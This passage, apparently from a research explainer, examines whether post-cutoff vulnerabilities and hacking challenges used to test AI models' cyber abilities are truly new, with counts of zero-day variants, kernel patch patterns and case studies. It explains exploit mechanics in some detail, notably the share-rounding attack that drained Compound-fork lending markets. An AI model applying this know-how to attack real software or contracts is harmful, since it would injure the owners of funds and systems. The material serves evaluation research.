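# How new are vulnerabilities and hacking challenges published after an AI model's training cutoff?

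## What a date after the training cutoff rules out and what it leaves open

AI developers and outside testers measure how well large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text and code, find and exploit software flaws. They usually run the model as an agent that reads files, runs commands and tries again over many steps without help. Such a test measures little if the training data already contained the answers, so evaluators prefer flaws and hacking challenges published after the training cutoff. But many of these resemble older ones that the model may well have read about, and the closer the resemblance, the less the date guarantees.

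### Terms

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability, roughly, as a flaw in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and gives each an identifier such as CVE-2022-30190. Its glossary marks "CVE" on its own as ambiguous, and security researchers do use it for the identifier, the catalogue entry and the vulnerability itself.

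A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when somebody finds or exploits it. Once they learn of it, they write a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) distinguish a PoC, which proves that the bug is real and reachable, from a working exploit, which gives an attacker a usable capability, such as running their own code on the machine.

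In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, players solve a security puzzle to recover a hidden string, the flag. They often publish write-ups of their solutions after the competition. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) notes that many of the real vulnerabilities from *KernelCTF*, a Google programme that rewards exploits against the Linux kernel, also have a public technical write-up and exploit code.

A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its training cutoff date. A post-cutoff item is a vulnerability or challenge that first became public after that date.

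### Why evaluators use the date

The worry is contamination, meaning that the training data contains material that gives away a test item or its solution. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked a model from the AI developer Anthropic to exploit known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. In a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086, its output referred to published exploitation walkthroughs. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of vulnerability discovery in applications, an agent rebuilt an authentication bypass in the file-sharing software ownCloud that had been public since November 2023, before the cutoff of every model in the test. It is hard to tell from outside whether the agent drew on its training data or worked out the flaw again.

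Korda and Evron (2026) argue in *OpenAnt* that models have probably trained on the standard collections of test vulnerabilities, which are public, so a high score may reflect memory. They evaluated their own system on flaws that nobody had reported. Other studies use published flaws and sort them by date. *JavaVulBench* (2026) labels vulnerabilities published before a model's cutoff "risky" and later ones "clean". Cheng and colleagues ran one of their tests on 12 exploits of smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move money), all reported after the latest cutoff of any model they tested.

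If an item first became public after the cutoff, the training data cannot contain its report, patch, exploit or write-up. This rules out the simplest explanation of a high score, that the model is repeating an answer it saw in training. But the date rules out only those documents, so calling the item "clean" on that basis is a strong claim.

Ruling anything out requires the right dates for both the vulnerability and the training cutoff. Evaluators commonly date a vulnerability by its catalogue entry, but the patch tends to come earlier. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two dates for 26,803 CVEs with patches on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, the maintainers had committed the fix before the entry appeared, with a median gap of 18 days and a mean of 147. The patch for a CVE published two weeks after the cutoff may therefore be in the model's training data. *Patch-to-PoC*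 avoids this problem by sorting its items by patch date. *SEC-bench* (2025) uses the date on which the CVE identifier was reserved, so the same bug can count as new in one study and old in another.

Cutoffs are also approximate. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the later stages, which shape the model's behaviour, can use newer data. For its model Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) gives a cutoff of September 2025 for the pretraining data and May 2026 for the rest, so a bug published in January 2026 is newer than the pretraining cutoff but not the later one. Anthropic lists two dates for a different reason. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Both fall in June 2026 for that model, but a model may have read material published after its reliable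 knowledge cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past the stated date, and the cutoffs measured in *LLMLagBench* (2025) often differ from the ones developers state. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, state no cutoff in the sources that *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) examined.

An evaluator can leave a margin after the stated cutoff, but this shrinks the sample. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) drops every CVE from the cutoff month when a developer names only a month, which leaves three distinct post-cutoff CVEs. A margin doesn't help if the agent can look up the answer during the test, since advisories from after the cutoff are on the internet too.

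### Five ways a new item can be familiar

In an invented example, an image viewer opens files in which each block of data starts with a number giving the block's length. The parser, the part of the program that reads the file, copies that many bytes into a 256-byte space without checking that they fit, so a file that declares 5,000 bytes overwrites the memory beyond that space. A researcher reports the missing check two months after a model's cutoff, the maintainers add one line of code, and a write-up follows. The report, the fix and the write-up were not in the training data. The bug could still be partly familiar to the model, as each of the following five possible histories shows.

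**It is nearly the same bug as an old one.** Three years earlier, the maintainers fixed a missing length check in the function that reads the image's colour table, but they did not look at the function next to it. The new bug is a variant, with the same cause in the same program, as are some other new bugs. A model that has read the old patch knows what to look for and roughly where. The new bug still gets its own CVE identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), since revised, call for separate identifiers when flaws can be fixed independently, and allow a new one for insecurity left by an incomplete fix. So a bug can get a new identifier because it needs a separate fix, even if the idea behind it is old.

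**It sits in copied code.** The viewer's programmers pasted the parser from an older library. The library's maintainers later noticed that a check was missing, published an advisory and added the check, but nobody updated the copy. The old advisory then describes the new bug almost line by line, but names another product. Under the 2024 rules, products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier. But if the people assigning identifiers are unsure whether the code is shared, they should assign separate ones, and an unrecognised copy can enter the catalogue as a new vulnerability.

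**A newly published vulnerability can sit in old code that the model has read.** For example, a parser may have been on a public site for ten years before anyone noticed its flaw. Models do train on such code, and NVIDIA has released 173 billion tokens (word fragments) of GitHub code that it gathered for pretraining. Carlini and colleagues report a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg, where the underlying mistake goes back to a 2003 commit. They argue that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine" because the bug cannot have appeared in the training data. This is right about the bug report, but the model may have read the code itself. Reading flawed code is very different from reading that it is flawed, and years of human review and automated testing had missed the problem in FFmpeg. Still, the model may already know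 the file format and how the functions fit together, which it would not know for a program written last month.

**It can be exploited with a known technique.** Suppose the missing check is new in every respect, but the overwritten memory has an ordinary layout, and a method from dozens of old write-ups turns the overflow into control of the program. Then the discovery is new, but the exploitation is routine. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that in their own results the model used well-understood techniques as building blocks, even where the vulnerabilities and the way it chained them were novel. An old bug can also require new work. Cheng and colleagues describe an exploit for CVE-2023-6702, a bug in the browser engine V8 for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. The model wrote one that worked nearly always. There was no public information about the method it used, according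 to the security researcher Seunghyun Lee.

**It belongs to a known class.** Missing length checks, for example, have been covered in textbooks for decades. The 2024 rules require every CVE record to name the type of vulnerability, preferably from a standard list, so most new bugs are published under an existing category. Korda and Evron built their system around one such pattern, in which attacker-controlled input reaches a dangerous operation without adequate checks. This pattern covers several classes but not others, such as missing resource limits. Of the five, knowing the class reveals the least, because the whole program still has to be searched for that kind of mistake.

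These histories can overlap. Experts would not be surprised to find a parser copied from an old library, with a familiar type of bug that can be exploited using a standard technique.

### Novelty as distance from the nearest precedent

The same point has a short formal version. Let x be the item, meaning the documents that disclose it: report, patch, exploit, write-up. Let D be the training corpus and d any document in it. Let s(x, d) be a measure of similarity that runs from 0 for unrelated to 1 for a full match. The argument from the date has two premises: everything in D is from before the cutoff, and x first appeared after it. It follows that

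x is not in D.

Nothing follows about the largest value that s(x, d) takes over all the documents d in D. That maximum can be 0.1 or 0.99, and the date is the same in either case. Novelty is what the maximum leaves over:

N(x) = 1 − max s(x, d), with the maximum taken over all d in D.

The value depends heavily on the choice of s. The image parser is again the example, with the history in which the maintainers had fixed the neighbouring function three years earlier. Both the bug and the figures are invented.

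| What s compares | Closest older document | max s | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is the same document | None | 0 | 1 |
| Shared wording of the patches | Fix to the colour-table function | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Cause and repair | Fix to the colour-table function | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Exploitation technique | Write-up about another program | 1 | 0 |
| Bug class | Any report of a missing length check | 1 | 0 |

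The measure in the top row gives every post-cutoff item a novelty of 1, and this is the only row that can be filled in from the date. By the measure in the bottom row, almost nothing is ever new, so neither measure helps to tell one item from another. The useful measures lie in between, and they disagree. The two patches, for example, share little text because the functions have different names and variables, yet anyone who understood the old patch could write the new one. Measures that match strings therefore tend to overstate novelty, and they miss most of what *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach the same solution in other words.

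The formula finds only the single closest document, so it can miss a solution that is spread over several. An old advisory might supply the cause and a tutorial the technique. Each would be only half similar to the new item, but a model trained on both would need little more to reach the solution. Most developers also do not publish D, so outsiders can compute the maximum directly only for models with open training data.

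### Recall, transfer and general skill

A model that solves most of a set of post-cutoff items could have done so in three ways, and an evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell them apart.

Recall means that the model reproduces an answer from its training data. For the image parser, it would reproduce the published exploit, or name the faulty line because the advisory named it. Transfer means that the model applies the solution of a close precedent, for instance by trying the idea behind a colour-table fix it has read on the next function. General skill means that it solves the problem without a close precedent, for instance by following the length field from the file to the copy and noticing that nothing limits it. A correctly dated post-cutoff item rules out recall of that item's own answer, but success on it may still reflect an unknown mix of transfer and general skill.

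*BioStudyBench* (2026), a biomedical experiment, suggests how well a model can do on new items without recall. Researchers took 2,131 papers that first appeared between July and September 2026, after the training cutoff of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Sol. They gave the model only a neutral version of each paper's question, with no data or tools, and asked it to guess the result and state whether it already knew the finding. Among papers that reported an effect and whose finding the model said it didn't know, it matched the direction and statistical significance 81% of the time. This is partly because the model tended to guess that there was an effect, and it was right only 17% of the time where papers reported none. But that tendency doesn't explain all of its accuracy, which also varied with the kind of study. Across all the papers with an effect, the model matched 87% of results from a heavily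 mined US health survey and 62% of those from a genetic method whose inputs vary from study to study. New answers are easier to guess when there are many precedents. Software may differ in degree, since a guessed exploit has to run.

Transfer is not cheating. Carlini and colleagues observe that most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities also reuse known classes, and a parser that lacks a length check is just as vulnerable when the attacker learned the trick from an older bug. There is also no sharp line between transfer and general skill, because a precedent can be a neighboring function, another program with the same flaw, or a textbook chapter. Which precedents should count against a score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone estimating how many of next year's ordinary bugs a model will find can count transfer in full, provided that those bugs resemble old ones as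 much as the test items do. An evaluator asking whether the model can find a kind of flaw that nobody has described needs items with no close precedent, and a date after the cutoff does not identify those.

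## Counts of new vulnerabilities that repeat old ones

Security researchers have taken several groups of new vulnerabilities and counted how many had close precedents. In the best-known counts, Google analysts examined zero-days that attackers had used and found that between a quarter and a half repeated an earlier bug. Other researchers have searched thousands of patches for recurring mistakes. Repetition is common, but each count depends on which bugs the researchers started with and how similar two bugs had to be to count as a repeat. None of the researchers started with a set of test items for AI models.

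### Zero-days that attackers exploited

Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, has tracked their known use in attacks since 2014. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, its researcher Stone judged 6 of the 24 zero-days from 2020 (25%) to be close relatives of vulnerabilities that were already public. Of the 18 tracked in 2022 by 15 June, Stone (2022) identified at least 9 (50%) as variants. For the whole of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days (41%).

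The analysts decided whether a bug was a variant by comparing its root cause, meaning the underlying flaw rather than the route the attacker took to it, with those of earlier bugs. One of the closest pairs from 2020 is in splwow64, a Windows program that helps older applications print. CVE-2019-0880 let an attacker who had taken over an Internet Explorer process choose what this more privileged program copied in its memory, and where to. CVE-2020-0986 allowed the same thing, and according to Stone, the only difference was the type of message the attacker sent.

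Another pair of bugs, six years apart, is in FreeType, a library that draws fonts. In both, FreeType reserved too little memory for images embedded in a font. In the 2014 bug, it calculated the image's size by multiplication, and the result was too large for its variable. The fix added a check for oversized images. In the 2020 bug, FreeType cut the width and height to fewer bits before multiplying them, so the calculated size was again too small. The check came after this step, and the new fix moved it before.

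Some of the other comparisons are weaker. Stone named two precedents for a bug in Chrome on Android but conceded that one was arguable. Stone also doubted that anyone had exploited the Firefox bug on the list, since nobody had found a way to do so without shutting down the process. With only 24 zero-days in the year, reclassifying one changes the share by about four percentage points.

The Firefox bug's precedent was also obscure. Mozilla found the earlier bug internally and patched it in December 2019, but didn't add a comment explaining the patch until March 2020. A model trained on data from before March could have seen the code change without learning why it was needed.

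### Incomplete fixes, repeated patterns and returning bugs

Google calls a patch correct if it stops all exploitation of the bug, and comprehensive if it covers every place that needs the fix. Variants appear when a patch lacks either quality, or when a later change undoes the patch.

An incomplete fix leaves the original flaw in place. Microsoft's patch for CVE-2021-1732, a bug in the Windows component win32k, blocked the known exploit's steps but did not remove the root cause. Attackers reached the same flaw by another path, which was assigned CVE-2022-21882. Apple made a smaller mistake in the iPhone's display software, where its fix checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small.

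A pattern can also recur in places that the fix never covered. JScript, Internet Explorer's old scripting engine, has a garbage collector that frees memory a script no longer needs. In a series of bugs, the collector failed to track a variable that was still in use, so the script could keep using memory that the engine had already freed. Attackers exploited four of these bugs between late 2018 and early 2020, each through a slightly different kind of variable or function call. One fix in the series was also incomplete, since the proof of concept for CVE-2019-1367 still worked after Microsoft's first patch. Google attributes all four exploits to the same attacker, who used the same exploitation method every time.

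Some bugs return after a good fix. In 2013, developers fixed a bug in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. A change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers exploited the bug in 2022. The Windows bug PetitPotam came back in a similar way within about a year.

Having read about the earlier bug helps a model most when that same bug returns, because the old patch is more or less the new one. After an incomplete fix, the old report still describes the cause, but the model has to find a new way to reach it. When the pattern recurs elsewhere, the model also has to find the new location. Google does not sort its 17 variants into these three groups, though Stone says many of the 2022 cases came from incomplete fixes.

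One well-known pair is less closely related than any of these. CVE-2021-40444 was an error in how MSHTML, Internet Explorer's page-rendering engine, interpreted web addresses. When someone opened a malicious Office document, the engine downloaded a file and ran code from it. Attackers also exploited CVE-2022-30190, nicknamed Follina, through Office documents, but there a specially formed link started a Windows diagnostic tool and passed it commands. Google's table lists the two as variants without explaining why. In both, a link in a document could reach something that runs code, but the component that ran the code was different. Anyone who knew the 2021 bug had a good reason to examine what else a link could start. They would still have had to discover that the diagnostic tool was vulnerable, which is much more work than changing a message type.

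### How the standard changes the count

Under a looser standard of similarity, nearly all new vulnerabilities can look familiar. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone found only two of 58 zero-days novel. One had an exceptionally sophisticated exploit, and the other escaped a browser-style sandbox (a barrier that confines a program) using only logic errors. The rest followed bug patterns, targets and techniques already known from public research. That makes 97% of the year's zero-days familiar, but this figure can't be compared with the 25% for 2020, which counts only bugs closely related to a specific earlier one.

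Even under one standard, how analysts classify a bug depends on how long they look. Google's full-year table for 2022 includes a Firefox bug and a Sophos firewall bug that were disclosed in March but are missing from the list of variants Stone published in June. Stone had also described a bug in the graphics driver of Google's Pixel phones as a repeat of one in another part of Linux, while the later table pairs it with an earlier bug in the same family of graphics drivers.

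Google's researchers have named at least three relatives of CVE-2022-41073, a Windows bug first associated with printing. The full-year table pairs it with CVE-2022-37987. Google Project Zero's *CVE-2022-41073* calls it the same bug as CVE-2022-29104, which Microsoft had patched in May 2022, and also lists a related report from 2015. In a conference talk, Stone and Forshaw traced it through a series of incomplete patches to a 2019 Project Zero report, which they thought might be the first variant. A less thorough investigation might have dated the precedent to 2022 instead of 2019, or found none.

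Google offers four possible reasons for the rise in variants since 2020: defenders may have become better at recognising variants or at detecting attacks that use them, attackers may be using more of them, or vendors may be fixing bugs less thoroughly. Only the last two would mean that repetition had become more common. In 2022, 11 of the 20 zero-days disclosed in the first half of the year were variants, compared with 6 of the 21 disclosed in the second half, but with so few bugs the difference could be due to chance.

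### Google's reviews after 2022

Google appears not to have published the share of variants for any year after 2022, when it was 41%. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) counted 97 exploited zero-days in 2023, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025. Neither review gives the number of variants. For 2024, Google's total at the time was 75, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*.

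Google also changed how it counts in its review of 2023, published in March 2024, by combining the records of two of its teams for the first time. This raised the 2022 total from 41 to 62. Nobody has published how many of the additional 21 were variants. If the original 41 are all in the larger set, the share of variants for 2022 is between 27% (if none of the additional 21 were variants) and 61% (if all of them were).

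The 2022 share is a poor guide to the zero-days of 2026, because there are reasons to expect both a rise and a fall since then. Stone and colleagues credit new protections with making some old types of attack nearly disappear. In 2023, for the first time since Google began seeing zero-days in Chrome, attackers exploited no use-after-free bugs there (bugs where a program goes on using memory it has already freed). Such protections push attackers towards new patterns. But attackers also turned to software components used in several products, where one bug can work against many targets. Charrier and colleagues still found many familiar problems in 2025, including two zero-days in image-handling code that attackers could exploit under the same conditions as a third bug.

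### Recurring mistakes in the Linux kernel

Google's analysts started from new bugs and looked for earlier ones like them. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, started from old patches instead. They grouped the patches by the mistake they corrected, then searched for places where the same mistake was still unfixed.

In the first step, they took 23 academic studies that had reported bugs in the Linux kernel and read all 1,910 patches that the kernel's maintainers had accepted from those studies' authors. They counted a misuse of a function or piece of code as a recurring pattern if at least two patches corrected it. They found 80 such patterns, covering 850 patches. Another 39 patches each corrected a misuse that no other patch in the collection corrected. The remaining 1,021 fell outside the study's scope, for instance because the bug depended on the timing of parallel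 tasks.

One of the patterns involves a function that sets up a queue for background work. If memory runs short, the function returns an empty result, which can crash code that uses it without checking. The kernel calls the function in more than 197 places, and developers had added the missing check in 16 separate patches, each of which fixed only the case at hand.

The 850 patches are 45% of the collection, with an average of nearly 11 per pattern. These figures reflect the choice of the 23 studies more than kernel bugs in general. Several of those studies built tools to find one kind of mistake throughout the kernel, such as missing checks or errors in counting references to an object. Such a tool produces many patches of the same kind.

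The second step used BugStone, a system that turns a single patch into a short rule, such as "this function can fail, so check its result". An ordinary program lists every place where the kernel uses the function, and a language model checks whether each use breaks the rule. With 135 rules, BugStone examined 148,664 pieces of code and flagged 22,568. The researchers checked a random 400 of these and confirmed that 246 broke the rule, which suggests that about 14,000 of the flagged pieces do.

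Far fewer than 14,000 of these are likely to be exploitable vulnerabilities. Of the 246, 22 could lead to the use of an invalid memory address, 80 leaked memory or other resources, and 85 were type errors, such as storing a number in too small a variable. The others included code that was only slow. Code can also break a rule harmlessly if the function that called it handles the failure. Still, a published fix can point to many similar mistakes, and any that later receives a CVE identifier will be listed as a new vulnerability even though it repeats a known kind of mistake.

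Wu and colleagues also measured how much a precedent helps a model. They separately showed six models the unfixed and fixed versions of a function, and gave credit only if the model called the unfixed version buggy and the fixed one safe. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| What the model received besides the code | Success rate, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% to 37% |
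| A patch for another bug with the same pattern | 39% to 78% |
| A rule derived from such a patch | 53% to 83% |

These six models were probably trained on many of the patches, since the kernel's history is public, yet most did no better than chance without a hint. Including a precedent in the prompt made a large difference, partly because it also identified which mistake to look for. A precedent that appears only in the training data may help much less, although current models are far more capable than these six and may make better use of such precedents.

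### Patch history across languages

A year later, Wu and a partly different team extended the approach beyond the kernel in *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026). They began with 19,325 high-severity CVEs published between 2022 and 2026. They could link 5,902 to open-source projects and confirm the fix for 2,710. Language models then compared the code before and after each fix and described the dangerous operation, what made it unsafe and how the fix changed that. This produced 1,757 rules from 2,662 of the CVEs.

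The team found the same patterns in many languages. Frequent ones include PHP programs writing untrusted text into a web page (27 CVEs), Python programs passing outside data to the system's command line without making it safe (13), and C programs copying too much data into a block of memory (4). The 13 Python cases came from different projects, so the mistake can recur without anyone copying code. But a pattern this broad is little more than a bug class, so knowing it does little to help a model with a new program.

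The broader sample averaged about 1.5 CVEs per rule, far fewer than the nearly 11 patches per pattern in the kernel study. It contains much less repetition of the narrow kind, probably because it did not come from tools built to find one mistake many times. The average also depends on how finely the rules are divided. When the team merged overlapping rules, leaving 1,033, it rose to 2.6.

They then searched 14 programs, including the operating system FreeBSD and the machine-learning library PyTorch, for places that broke the rules. They found 2,933 suspected bugs. The system tried to confirm 2,125 of them and rejected 1,099. For 644, it obtained evidence from the running program, such as a crash or a memory error, and for 62 it demonstrated an exploit to its strictest standard. The other 808 had not yet been tested. Old fixes can help find large numbers of new bugs, but these totals don't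 show what proportion of all the new bugs in a program could be found this way.

Two further experiments come closer to that. In the first, Wu and colleagues searched an old version of wolfSSL, a library for encrypted communication, for 64 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed and fixed. With one small model, the rule-based system flagged the right function for 33 of them, or 52%. Three systems that did not use these rules found 22, 15 and 3. This suggests that about half of the later bugs resembled a past fix in the collection. However, the rules came from CVEs published as late as 2026, so the 52% figure is too high if any of the rules derive from wolfSSL's own later fixes. The figure also includes bugs that a model might have found without a rule, as the other systems did.

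The second experiment used Pillow, a Python image library. The rules flagged only 7 of the 21 vulnerabilities disclosed after the chosen version. An automatic filter wrongly discarded 2 of those, and the model reported 4 of the remaining 5 at least once in ten runs. That is 19% of the 21, compared with 52% in the first experiment, which searched another open-source library with much the same rules. Even the 7 may overstate how closely the new bugs resemble old ones, because the rules flagged 30,594 places in Pillow altogether. For 8 of the bugs the rules missed, the collection had no rule for that type of weakness.

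### Copied code

When programmers copy code from another project, they can copy its vulnerabilities too. Apple and Microsoft each copied Adobe's font software more than 20 years ago and developed it separately. In November 2014 a researcher told Microsoft that one operation in its copy mishandled a negative number of inputs. Six years later, attackers exploited the same mistake in a different operation in Apple's copy. Stone had little doubt that studying Microsoft's fix would help an attacker find the Apple bug, but did not think Apple could necessarily have been expected to pick up the fix.

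One bug in a shared library can also affect several products, even when no separate copy is out of date. In 2023, attackers exploited a bug in a video library that affected Chrome, Firefox, iOS and Android. In another case, Stone and colleagues are highly confident that CVE-2023-4863, assigned for Chrome, and CVE-2023-41064, assigned for Apple's image software, are the same bug. An evaluator who picked test items by identifier could count one bug twice, or treat it as new when it was already public under another identifier.

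There is less evidence on how often new vulnerabilities repeat old ones. Two early search tools, ReDeBug and VUDDY, found unpatched copies of known vulnerable code on a large scale, according to Wu and colleagues' 2026 study. But the share of new CVEs that come from copied code remains unclear, and it can't be inferred from the number of copies. Most copies may never receive their own identifier, because nobody reports them or because they share the original's.

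### Why the share differs from one test set to another

The share of variants among post-cutoff test items may differ from Google's 41%, partly because exploited zero-days are a small and unusual group. Attackers choose bugs that work against widely used products, and a known pattern saves them effort. Defenders then have to detect the attack, which may be easier if they already know a related bug. Many of Google's cases are also in closed products such as Windows and Microsoft Exchange, while evaluators often prefer open-source programs that they can build and run. Variants could be more or less common in those programs.

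The larger problem is timing. Google asks whether a bug had an earlier relative, but for an AI model the relative also has to be older than the training cutoff. If c is the cutoff, t(x) the date when item x became public and p(x) the date of its closest precedent, a post-cutoff item has a precedent that could be in the training data only if

p(x) < c < t(x).

Google counts a vulnerability as a variant even if the earlier bug it repeats also appeared after the model's cutoff, in which case that bug is not a precedent for the model. For each variant, Google's table for 2022 gives either an earlier CVE or the year of an earlier bug or fix, which makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. The estimate below is for a hypothetical test of three models on all 41 zero-days, and uses the year in the CVE identifier where the table gives no other date.

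| Imagined training cutoff | Variants with a listed precedent from before the cutoff | Share of the 41 zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2 | 5% |
| End of 2020 | 3 | 7% |
| End of 2021 | 15 | 37% |

Every row covers the same 41 bugs and uses the same judgments from Google. The share changes because 12 of the 17 listed precedents date from 2021. These figures are rough and probably somewhat low, because the table does not list every older related bug. For example, it omits the 2019 report behind CVE-2022-41073 and a 2016 precedent that Stone gave for a Chrome bug. Adding those two would raise the first row from 5% to 10%. Oddly, the precedent the table gives for one Exchange bug has an identifier from 2023, a year later than the bug itself.

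A longer gap between the cutoff and the test items therefore leaves more of the close precedents outside the training data, as well as allowing for an inaccurate cutoff date. If two models with different cutoffs are tested on the same items, the one with the later cutoff may do better partly because its training data covers more of the precedents.

An average measured elsewhere is a poor guide to a small test set. The kernel study, for example, was left with three post-cutoff CVEs. Even if each had a 41% chance of being a variant, independently of the others, there would be a 20% chance that none of them was and a 7% chance that all three were.

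Evaluators therefore have to search for the closest earlier bug to each of their own items, state what kind of similarity they accept, and check whether that bug became public before the cutoff of each model they test. A brief search that finds nothing is weak evidence of novelty, because Google's own researchers took a long time to trace some of these bugs to the earliest related ones.

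## Case reports of new bugs and exploits traced to older ones

Counts of variants show that older bugs existed, but not how much they helped anyone find or exploit the new ones. Individual cases give a better idea of how much they helped, because researchers have published what the model or attacker started from and still had to work out. In some cases, an old attack worked again almost unchanged. In others, the older material gave little more than a place to start looking, and for a few recent exploits nobody has pointed to a precedent.

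### A past code change as the starting point

Big Sleep is a language-model agent built by Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In 2024 it found an exploitable memory bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Project Zero believes this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a bug in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

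The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the developers' message and the altered lines, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might still be unfixed, which researchers call variant analysis.

Part of the motivation was that attackers kept exploiting variants of patched bugs. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, was evidently missing these variants. The team also thought that variant analysis suited the language models of the time better than an open-ended search. Starting from an earlier fix gives an agent a specific theory to test, that a similar bug probably exists somewhere else, whereas an agent told only to find a vulnerability could begin almost anywhere.

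The bug the agent found had little in common with the change it started from, which altered how SQLite handles conditions shared by several branches of a query. The agent suspected a mistake in the new code, but the accompanying test needed an extension that its copy of SQLite lacked. It therefore substituted a built-in table that generates series of numbers. The function that plans queries on this table had a different bug. SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 as a special value for the row's identifier. The function subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a list, so when given −1, it wrote to position −2, in memory before the start of the list.

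The earlier change led the agent to the right area with a vague suspicion, and the agent found the actual mistake along the way. Project Zero calls the mistake only loosely related to the change, and says this often happens when people do variant analysis. The SQLite bug would probably not count as a variant by the root-cause standard that Google's analysts apply to exploited zero-days.

The agent also had help from its training data. It often chose the number-series table without first looking up which tables existed, and the team said it seemed to know far more about SQLite than they did. The faulty lines were probably too recent for the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to have read, since no official release contained them and an older version of the same function did not have the bug.

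It is unclear how hard the bug was to find. The team ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding it. But the existing fuzzing set-ups had missed it for mundane reasons. One left out the number-series table, and another tested the older version of the function. The team thought at the time that a fuzzer built specifically for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

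### One flaw in many copies of the same lending code

The SQLite case was distantly related to the older material, but some attacks on smart contracts are much closer to their precedents. Compound V2 is a set of contracts through which people lend and borrow digital coins. Anyone may copy its code, and more than 100 other protocols are copies, known as forks, according to BlockSec's *Hundred Finance Incident* (2024).

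Compound keeps a separate pool, or market, for each coin. Depositors receive shares in the pool, which they can use as collateral to borrow from other pools. Each share is worth the pool's coins divided by the number of shares. When a depositor withdraws coins, the contract divides the requested amount by the value of a share to work out how many shares to take back, and rounds the result down to a whole number. Savon's *AAVE and Compound Forking* gives the example of 199 / 100, which comes out as 1.

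How much this matters depends on the number of shares. In the invented example below, one depositor owns all the shares in a pool of 1,000 coins and withdraws 999 coins.

| Shares in the pool | Value of one share | Exact number of shares due | Shares the contract takes | Coins paid beyond their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 99.9 | 99 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.99 | 9 | 99 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.998 | 1 | 499 |

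The error is always smaller than the value of one share, so it is negligible when there are many shares and each is worth little. With only two shares, it can be almost half the pool. After the withdrawal in the bottom row, one share remains, backed by one coin.

So far the depositor has only taken back their own money. The damage comes from a loan they took out earlier, when each share was still worth 500. The loan required one share as collateral, and the contract allows the withdrawal because it checks only the number of shares, and one is left. The depositor keeps the borrowed coins and abandons the remaining share, which is now almost worthless, so the pool that made the loan bears the loss.

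This doesn't work in a busy market, which has far too many shares. A new market starts out empty, so an attacker who deposits first can reduce it to two shares. Auditors had examined Compound's own code, which had run for years and had a good reputation. The rounding had been in that code all along, but it became dangerous when forks opened empty markets.

In April 2023, an attacker took about $7.4 million from one fork, Hundred Finance. BlockSec describes a pool that held about 500 bitcoin-backed coins but had only two share units outstanding. The contract calculated that it should take back slightly less than two units and rounded down to one, as in the bottom row of the table. Later that year, another fork, Onyx, lost $2.1 million five days after it opened a market for a joke currency called PEPE, where nobody had deposited anything. In DL News' *Hacker drains $2.1m through memecoin lending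 market on Onyx Protocol*, BlockSec's Matthew Jiang said the core steps were the same as at Hundred Finance and only the markets differed. Savon lists a third Compound fork, Midas Capital, as a victim of the same kind of attack.

For a model with a training cutoff in July 2023, the Onyx attack would count as post-cutoff because the victim, the market and the transactions were all new, but the vulnerability was already public. A model that had read about the Hundred Finance attack would only have to recognise Onyx as a Compound fork and notice the empty market. A correct answer would show that the model could apply a known attack to another copy of the same code, which is useful to an attacker but involves very little discovery.

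The same idea also worked against forks of Aave, another lending protocol, whose code was not copied from Compound. In a Compound fork, an attacker can raise the value of a share by sending coins directly to the pool. This does not work in forks of Aave V2, so attackers raised it through the fees on repeated short-term loans. Aave's code also rounds differently, to the nearest whole number, so a withdrawal worth 1.49 shares deducts only one share. Savon names HopeLend and Radiant as victims. A search for copied code would connect Onyx with Hundred Finance but would probably miss the connection with Radiant, even though anyone who understood the Hundred Finance attack already knew much of the idea behind the Radiant one.

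### Twelve smart-contract exploits from 2026

The Compound forks show that a recent date is weak evidence that a smart-contract exploit is original. This affects SCONE-bench, a test that Anthropic developed with outside researchers. A model has to find a vulnerability in a contract and steal the contract's funds in a local simulation. For the 2026 version, Cheng and colleagues used 12 exploits from DefiHackLabs, a dataset of real exploits, that were reported after 1 January 2026.

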